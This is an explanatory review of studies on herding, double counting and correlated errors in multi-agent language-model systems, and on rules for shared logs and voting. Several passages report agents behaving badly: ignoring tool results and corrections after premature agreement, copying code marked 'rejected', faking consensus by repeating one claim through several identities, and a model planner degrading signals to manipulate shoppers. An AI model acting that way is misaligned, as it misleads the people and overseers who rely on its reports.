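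*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) credits the formula to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler. The formula comes from averaging numerical estimates. If each estimate has an error variance of σ², the average of k independent estimates has a variance of σ²/k. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is σ²[1 + (k−1)ρ]/k, because averaging doesn't cancel the error that the estimates share.

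Later entries in a cascade add nothing because the agents that wrote them ignored their own test results, but those agents could still post the results. When entries rest on one source, every agent has already used its evidence, so there is little left to recover. If all ten agents attach the same error report, the reader has ten copies of one report. The order of the entries doesn't matter, since the first has no more influence than the last. Each entry adds something unless ρ is 1. At ρ = 0.5, the second entry is worth a third of an independent report and the tenth about a fiftieth.

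### Two sources and six reports

A reader who treats entries from one source as independent is double counting, as Eyster and Rabin's naive reader does with copied entries. Shao and colleagues measured how much language models double count. In each of 2,976 problems, a model had to estimate the probability that a statement was true. Two sources each had a view of the statement, and the model received three reports of each view. The reports could contain errors of their own. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the correlation between two reports from the same source was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. The prompt contained all these figures, the source of each report and the prior probability, so the model could have used Bayes' rule to work out the exact answer.

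Three agreeing reports from one source should count as 3 independent reports when the correlation is 0, as 1.7 when it is 0.3, as 1.3 when it is 0.6 and as 1 when it is 1. (The formula gives 1.9 and 1.4 for the two middle cases, because it assumes normally distributed errors and is only approximate for true-or-false reports.)

All but three of the 5,952 answers from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact one. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three agreeing reports as 3.9, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.9 independent ones at the four levels of correlation, the last of which is 1. At that level the three reports should count as one and move an even prior to 65%, but Haiku's weight of 2.9 corresponds to 86%. Two open-weight models over-counted even more at this level, Qwen2.5-32B with a weight of 3.4 and Gemma 3 27B with 5.5, which corresponds to 97%. GPT-6 Luna instead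 gave the reports too little weight, and more than half of its answers repeated the prior.

Haiku's 3.9 can't be double counting, because all the reports are independent at a correlation of 0, so part of its excess is general overconfidence. But the excess grew from 1.3 to 2.9 times the correct weight as the correlation rose, which is what double counting would produce. Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with their reasoning modes off, so the gap between the models may be due partly to these settings. In a later run on 998 of the problems, Shao and colleagues told Haiku not to show its working, and it gave 75 near-exact answers, down from 375.

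### Why counting each source once can hurt

Shao and colleagues also tested a common remedy, which was to tell the models to use only the earliest report from each source. Suppose that the prior is even and that each source gives three reports. All three from the first source favour "true", while the second source's first report favours "false" and its other two favour "true". A model that follows the instruction keeps one report for each side and puts the probability of "true" at 50%. If the reports are independent, five out of six favour "true" and the correct probability is 92%. Even at a correlation of 0.3, it is 84%.

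The table shows the typical distance from the exact answer in percentage points (the square root of the mean squared difference).

| Correlation within a source | Haiku, no instruction | Haiku, instruction | Opus and Sol, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 21 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 18 | 3 | 0 |

Opus and Sol followed the instruction every time, and it made their answers worse whenever a source's later reports held any new information. Haiku also followed it closely, but improved only at the two higher correlations, where double counting had caused more error than discarding the later reports did. Luna's error at a correlation of 0 fell from 28 points to 25, although it gave the answer the instruction called for only 22% of the time. In all but one of the cases where it gave that answer, the answer was the prior. Luna's error fell because its original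 answers were so close to the prior that even an imprecise move towards the evidence improved them.

The instruction suits exact copies, but it wastes information when several agents have each read the same source and made their own mistakes. Taking the majority of each source's reports would lose less information. Shao and colleagues calculate that a model that did this perfectly would be off by 14 points instead of 21 at a correlation of 0, but they didn't test this on the models. They tested a vaguer note that warned against both over-counting and under-counting. It did almost no harm but only reduced Haiku's error at a correlation of 1 from 18 points to 17.

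A reader of a real log doesn't know the correlation between entries. When Shao and colleagues replaced the numerical correlation with a verbal description, Opus gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.9, when the correct weight was 1.7. Capable models can therefore do well with rough information about dependence, but they still need to know which entries share a source.

### Copies in different words

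Without such information, repetition can be very persuasive. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models judged false claims about invented people as "true", "unsure" or "false". Phi-4 accepted a claim 33% of the time after one report and 96% after three identical copies. Gemini Pro's acceptance rose from 11% to 59% with three identical copies, and to 100% when the three reports were worded differently. Log entries that repeat a finding usually differ in wording, because agents tend to restate it in their own words.

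In another part of the experiment, a note explained that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. With this note, Gemini Flash accepted the claim 20% of the time after ten copies but 79% after three, and the note had no effect when the reports had different wording. Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 showed no significant change. Telling a model that entries share a source therefore does not always stop it from double counting them.

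Software that removes duplicates can fail for a similar reason. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) reports tests in which such a program responded strongly to how similar the reports looked but barely to whether they came from the same evidence. Adding more reports from the same evidence and combining them as if they were independent produced a severely overconfident result. Adding reports from separate evidence removed the problem.

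### Mistakes that models share

Agents with separate documents can still make the same mistakes if they run on the same model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) asked four small models questions about common misconceptions. The models could not influence one another. Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between two runs of the same model, so ten runs were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Between two different models the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

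They also ran betting markets with 5 to 40 copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% regardless of the number of agents, and a single copy working alone scored 70%.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) explains why a model's errors don't cancel out over many runs. Fifteen small models made rough numerical estimates, many times per question. One run's deviation from its model's average on a question was unrelated to another run's deviation. But the average was wrong, so more runs only bring the group closer to a wrong answer. Over four sets of questions, the correlation between two single answers was 0.73 to 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 when they came from different models.

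Training accounts for some of the shared error. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that raters prefer. The error correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. For Llama, making the answers more random reduced the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy, but adding still more randomness lowered accuracy by about seven points. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

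### Whether mixing models helps

Mixing models raised the effective number in these studies, but it remained close to two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same company than between other pairs, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.46.

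All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, so the odds that a unanimous answer was right were about 10 to 1. If the models' errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%, and the odds would have been several thousand to 1. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was wrong on 37% of the items on which the models disagreed. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and some items were ambiguous, so not every error was a clear mistake.

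The nine models' majority vote scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two similar sets of questions, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern for 15 models answering multiple-choice questions, with 84.3% for the majority vote and 90.5% for the best model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. However, identifying the best model requires knowing the answers to some of the questions, so a majority vote may still be sensible for someone who doesn't have them.

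Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tried to improve a mixed group's forecasts by learning how much weight to give each model. Fifteen models estimated probabilities for 254 questions from a prediction market. Douven fitted the weights on 160 questions and tested them on the other 94, which were settled after every model's training data ended. The measure was the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.

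| Method | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Plain average of 15 models | 0.313 |
| Answering 50% every time | 0.250 |
| Learned weights, neural network | 0.264 |
| Learned weights, logistic regression | 0.241 |

The plain average was worse than answering 50% every time, and it ranked true statements above false ones no more often than chance. Learned weights beat every individual model, but only one of the two methods beat a constant 50%, and only slightly.

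Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Douven found that a model's weight correlated at 0.48 with how independent its errors were and hardly at all with its accuracy, and concluded that the benefit came from the variety of errors. With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 could be chance. The method needs earlier questions with known answers, which the reader of a log may not have.

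Better models won't necessarily make more independent errors. According to *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Kim and colleagues compared more than 300 language models and found that the larger and more accurate ones had the most correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. These models make fewer mistakes, but a second one is less likely to catch those that remain.

### Agents that retrieve the same documents

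Agents often search for documents before they act, and similar searches may return the same pages. Song (2026) isolated the effect of this overlap in *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, a workshop talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Agents traded cryptocurrencies in a simulation based on past prices, with the same market data and risk limits and no way to communicate. Song varied the share of retrieved documents that the agents had in common, from none to all.

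The average correlation between two agents' actions rose from 0.04 when their documents had no overlap to 0.41 as the overlap grew, and the agents' combined holdings became more volatile. Their average profits did not systematically improve, so an observer would have been wrong to take the growing agreement as a sign of better decisions. The agents herded without a cascade, since none of them could see what the others did. The formula for the effective number needs the correlation between agents' errors, so the 0.41, which is a correlation between their actions, can't be used in it. Every agent saw the same prices even when the documents had no overlap, so in this setting giving agents different documents was enough to prevent most of the herding.

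## Rules on who reads the log, when, and what entries contain

Agents with their own evidence can still lose their independence if they read one another's conclusions before committing to an answer. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss by asking the agents in a failed system which part of it had caused the failure. The cases came from a team of twelve trading agents with a planted fault in one of them, a simulated children's rehabilitation clinic with three agents and up to five planted faults, and the Who&When benchmark, which consists of 121 naturally occurring failures in teams of two to four agents.

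Each agent first assessed its own conduct and the other agents' in writing. It then voted privately for one or more parts of the system, or for none, and a program picked the part with the most votes (or the top few, if there were several faults). In one condition, agents voted immediately after writing their assessments. In another, they first read a summary of everyone's assessments, which listed the parts that more than one agent had flagged. In a third, they also questioned one another before voting.

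| System | Model | Unanimous votes, before and after reading | Accuracy, voting before reading | Accuracy, voting after reading | Accuracy, voting after questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% → 55% | 85% | 36% | 67% |
| Trading | GPT-OSS 120B | 0% → 43% | 83% | 34% | 48% |
| Trading | GPT-OSS 20B | 4% → 30% | 67% | 54% | 50% |
| Clinic | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39% → 69% | 63% | 58% | 42% |
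| Clinic | GPT-OSS 120B | 10% → 62% | 47% | 45% | 29% |
| Clinic | GPT-OSS 20B | 31% → 79% | 31% | 32% | 19% |
| Who&When | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27% → 57% | 55% | 58% | 58% |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 120B | 23% → 69% | 48% | 50% | 54% |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 20B | 36% → 73% | 50% | 46% | 50% |

Unanimity rose in all nine cases, from a range of 0–39% to a range of 30–79%, but accuracy never improved significantly.

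### Why the trading agents blamed the wrong colleague

In the trading sessions, the Fundamentals Analyst's data feed reported company results from after the simulated date, which was odd but harmless. Most agents mentioned this in their assessments. When they voted before reading the log, they named whatever they judged most serious, usually the planted fault. After reading that most of the other agents had flagged the Fundamentals Analyst, many added that analyst to their votes and kept their own suspect.

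Suppose five of the twelve agents suspect the real culprit and the other seven suspect nobody, so the culprit wins with five votes. If all twelve then add the Fundamentals Analyst as a suspect, the analyst wins by twelve votes to five, even though no agent has withdrawn its vote for the culprit. With DeepSeek and GPT-OSS 120B, about half of the group's verdicts changed from right to wrong in this condition, and none changed from wrong to right.

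Dellibarda Varela and colleagues call this an information cascade in which the agents keep their private signals. It is a herd by the definition used here, because the votes still depended on what each agent had found. The votes contained the right answer, but the counting rule failed to single it out. The researchers suggest giving less weight to votes that name several parts, but if every agent names the same two parts, those two stay tied however the votes are weighted. They also suggest asking each agent for a single root cause, which looks more promising, but they tested neither idea.

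On Who&When, GPT-OSS 120B agents voted exactly right 20% of the time before reading the assessments and 36% afterwards, but the group's accuracy barely changed. This can happen when one agent in a team of three finds the culprit and the other two abstain, so the group is right with only one correct vote in three. If the other two then read the assessments and agree, all three votes are right but the group's answer stays the same.

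Questioning reduced unanimity in eight of the nine cases, but it also gave agents more suspects to name. In the trading system, questioning was 17 to 35 points less accurate than voting before reading and used four to six times as many tokens.

Writing an assessment helped when the agents voted before reading anyone else's. GPT-OSS 20B agents that voted from the trading record alone accused 7.6 of the 15 parts on average, and the group was right 37% of the time. After writing their own assessments, they accused an average of 0.5, and the group was right 67% of the time. Voting before reading also beat a single outside model in all nine cases. That comparison may be too favourable, because the counting program used the true number of faults. The comparison between voting before and after reading doesn't have this problem.

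### Hiding the log from the first few agents

An operator could hide the log from the first few agents and show it to the rest. Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, studied this rule for people and called the early deciders "guinea pigs". They have to act on their own signals, so everyone after them can learn from their choices. Sgroi also suggests that firms' promotions can be seen as attempts to overcome herding.

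In the software example with q = 2/3, suppose the first five agents log their test results without reading the log, and all later agents read it as usual.

1. With probability 4.5%, at least four of the five tests are wrong. The wrong answer leads by three or more, and a wrong cascade begins.
2. With probability 16.5%, three are wrong and two are right. The wrong answer leads by one, and from there the log ends up wrong 47% of the time.
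3. With probability 32.9%, two are wrong and three are right. The right answer leads by one, and the log ends up wrong 7% of the time.

The total chance of a wrong cascade falls from 20% to 14.4%, and with nine sealed entries it falls to 10.4%. That is lower than the 14.5% error rate of a simple majority of nine, because a five-to-four split doesn't start a cascade, so later agents keep adding test results.

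The sealed agents lose useful information because they can't read the log. Agents 3 and 4 would have been wrong 26% of the time if they had read it, and agent 5 would have been wrong 23% of the time. With sealed entries, each of them is wrong 33% of the time. Five sealed entries therefore reduce the expected number of wrong entries only in groups of at least 12 agents, and nine only in groups of at least 18. The extra errors matter less if only the group's final answer is used, and the sealed agents can all work at once.

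Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, note that the best number of guinea pigs grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. They analyse a different rule, in which agents anywhere in the sequence occasionally ignore the log and follow their own signals. Readers don't need to know which entries are independent, only how common they are. The contrary entries eventually break wrong cascades, much as noisy guesses did in the urn experiment. In the long run, the best policy is for agent t to ignore the log with a probability proportional to 1/t. At q = 2/3, their formula makes about the first 34 agents always ignore the log, so a team smaller than that would never use it. Agent 100 ignores it 35% of the time, and agent 1,000 only 3.5%.

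Both rules rest on theory. The closest test on agents is by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, who sealed every vote instead of only the first few. Their test also shows that a sealed judgement has to stay in the record and count towards the answer. The trading agents had all written their own assessments before they read the summary, and in Gong and colleagues' experiment, answering first did not protect agents that then read a wrong message. If an agent can revise its entry after reading the others, later readers lose the independent evidence.

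Hiding the log may also reduce the temptation to copy an answer instead of running a test. Glazer, Kremer and Perry, in *Crowd Learning without Herding*, study when a planner should reveal others' choices to people who face this temptation, and how much to reveal. Their work is also theoretical, but an operator could apply it by opening the log to each agent only after that agent has posted a test result.

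### Who writes first, and whom everyone reads

If some agents are better than others, the operator can also choose their order. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested this with debates between one strong model and two copies of a weaker one. The three took turns for four rounds, and the group's answer was the majority answer in the last round. Across ten combinations of models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, the strong model alone was right 62.3% of the time and the weaker one 41.3%.

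When the two sides started with different answers and the debate settled on one of them, the group chose the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. Order had a much smaller effect on the group's accuracy, which was 68.8% when the strong model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. Xu and colleagues cite another experiment in which viewpoints written independently had more influence when they appeared later in the prompt. The first speaker's advantage therefore probably comes from the others writing their answers in response to it, rather than from its position in the prompt.

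In the basic cascade model, the opposite order works better. Suppose one agent's test is right 80% of the time, the others' tests are right two-thirds of the time, and every reader knows this. If the better agent goes first, no later agent's test can outweigh its result, so the log is wrong 20% of the time. If it goes third, its test can cancel two contrary entries, and the log is wrong 14.7% of the time. But this improvement depends on readers giving a late entry its full weight, which the models in the debates seem not to have done.

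A prompt that made the strong model less agreeable recovered part of the loss. When the strong model spoke last with this prompt, its influence rose by 9.6 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6 points. When Xu and colleagues also made the weak models more agreeable, the strong model prevailed even more often, but accuracy was lower than with the first prompt alone, so the weak models had evidently been contributing to accuracy.

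In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a rule on whose messages each agent reads. In one task, 24 copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B each held a different clue to a problem, and the researchers put a confident agent with the wrong answer in the most prominent position. When agents read messages only from their most prominent peers, the group usually adopted the wrong answer. Letting them read messages from a wide range of peers raised accuracy by 64 percentage points.

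The researchers also tried reducing an agent's exposure whenever it had received more than its share of attention. Accuracy then rose from 10% to 61% over the discussion, but only from 5% to 18% in a social deduction game, partly because the game had fewer rounds. The harm seems to come more from everyone reading the same source than from each agent reading little. If so, an operator should avoid showing every agent the same few entries at the top of a log.

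### Agreement before the evidence is in

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for what went wrong between agents in 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. Language models did most of the labelling, and their labels largely matched those of human annotators.

In 11.6% of debates where agents agreed too early, they later ignored a tool result, 2.8 times the rate in debates that reached the same round without early agreement. They later ignored a correction in 16.5%, 1.6 times the comparable rate. Early agreement was also 1.4 times as common as expected after an ignored tool result. The study can't show that one error caused the other, because a hard question could produce both.

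Reasoning errors appeared in about 35% of both successful and failed debates, but premature agreement appeared in 71% of failed debates and only 20% of successful ones. Groups that began with a wrong majority recovered about a third of the time. They recovered 60% of the time on medical questions, where agents discussed more evidence, and 11% of the time on ethics questions.

Pitre and colleagues recommend that agents check the evidence and preserve dissenting answers before they agree, but they didn't test this rule. They trained a program to predict premature agreement one round ahead. It caught 69% of cases, and 60% of its warnings were correct, but they didn't test whether acting on the warnings improves the answers. Giving agents a search tool cut failures from 75% to 36% on two sets of questions that require combining facts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly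 reduce failures. The study examined debates, which differ from work on a shared log, and it didn't cover agents that interact mainly through files or memory.

### Evidence, probabilities and conclusions

If agents write probabilities instead of verdicts, readers of the software log can work out every test result, provided each test is informative by itself. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give an example where each agent's information is uninformative by itself. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If the two types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that they match, whatever it has seen. A reader can't tell from these reports whether the connectors match, but could if the agents wrote down the connector types instead.

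To measure what probabilities leave out, let Y be the answer, S the information that all agents share, U their private evidence, and P the exact probabilities they would report. The loss is

H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U),

where H is the uncertainty about Y that remains after learning what stands to the right of the bar. For the connectors, one bit of uncertainty remains with the probabilities and none with the evidence, so the loss is one bit, the whole answer. In a separate task with nine different levels of loss, the extra error of the model Qwen3.5-27B closely matched the prediction.

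In a harder version of the connector task, agents also had to compare capacity and temperature limits. Combining their probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When a program passed on the specifications themselves, a model answered all 60 correctly.

Probabilities were enough when three agents each had a separate sensor reading about the same machine and all shared one inspection, but a reader still has to avoid counting the inspection three times. If the inspection gives odds of 4 to 1 that the machine is faulty, and each sensor, right 70% of the time, also points to a fault, each agent should report odds of 9.3 to 1. Multiplying the three reports gives 813 to 1. Dividing by 4 twice removes the two extra counts of the inspection and gives the correct odds of 51 to 1.

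The writer of an entry may not know which evidence a later reader will need. In another task, one agent held a table of yes-or-no service decisions and another had an error code to look up. With a limit of 64 tokens for all their messages, the agents answered all 100 questions correctly when the second agent asked first. They answered 74 correctly when the first agent had to send entries without knowing the code. More compact encoding removed this difference for small tables.

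Including all the evidence in an entry doesn't guarantee that the reader will use it correctly. When Chu and Shen sent a model a complete table of 1,024 decisions in compact form, it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 when its reasoning could run eight times as long. The models were small and the tasks artificial, but the results suggest that an entry should state its conclusion, attach the evidence behind it, and make that evidence easy to look up.

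Readers also need to know where the evidence came from. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agent systems record what changed a belief, which evidence supported the change, and whether the source was reliable and independent. Without such a record, an agent can store an early mistake as an assumption and later read it as confirmation. A group of agents can also create false agreement by repeating one claim through several identities.

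If ten entries cite the same error report, a reader can open the report and count it once. Li and colleagues' proposal is untested, but Shao and colleagues' results suggest that the best models could use such records well, while weaker ones might still double count. Agents copied code that their team's record had marked "rejected", so a label doesn't ensure that readers act on it.

### Paying for better tests

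An operator can also reduce errors by giving some agents better tests. Arghal, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering the Herd*, worked out when this is worth the cost. Their model adds to the basic cascade a planner who sets the accuracy of each agent's private signal and pays for anything above a baseline. The planner doesn't know the truth either, and everyone can see how accurate each signal was. A planner who wants the agents to be right should choose according to the public belief:

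- When it is near 50%, the planner should pay for a perfect signal, unless the cost is too high.
- When it is somewhat stronger, the planner should pay for just enough accuracy to match it.
- When it is very strong, the planner should pay nothing and accept the cascade.

In the software example, two entries for cause A bring the public belief to 80%, so raising the accuracy of agent 3's test from 67% to 75% would waste money. A test that is right 80% of the time can cancel the two entries. If the operator buys one such test as soon as a cascade would otherwise begin, the chance that the log ends up wrong falls from 20% to 10.4%, about the same as with nine sealed entries. A planner who considers only the current agent stops paying too soon, because later agents also benefit from the better signal.

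Arghal and colleagues also ran simulations with language models as the planner and a series of shoppers deciding whether to buy a car. The shoppers reacted too little to signals that agreed with their beliefs and too strongly to signals that contradicted them, so they ignored their own signals only when the public belief was stronger than the theory predicts. The model planner's choices were mostly within 10% of the theoretical optimum, but it cut spending gradually as the public belief grew stronger instead of stopping at a threshold. The policy calculated for perfectly rational shoppers worked less well on these shoppers, so an operator would need to measure how real agents respond before deciding when to stop paying.

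A planner who wanted shoppers to buy regardless of the car's quality could use the same control to make the shoppers' signals less accurate just when bad news might have changed their minds. When the car was bad, such planners reduced the shoppers' welfare by 40 to 50% without giving false information.
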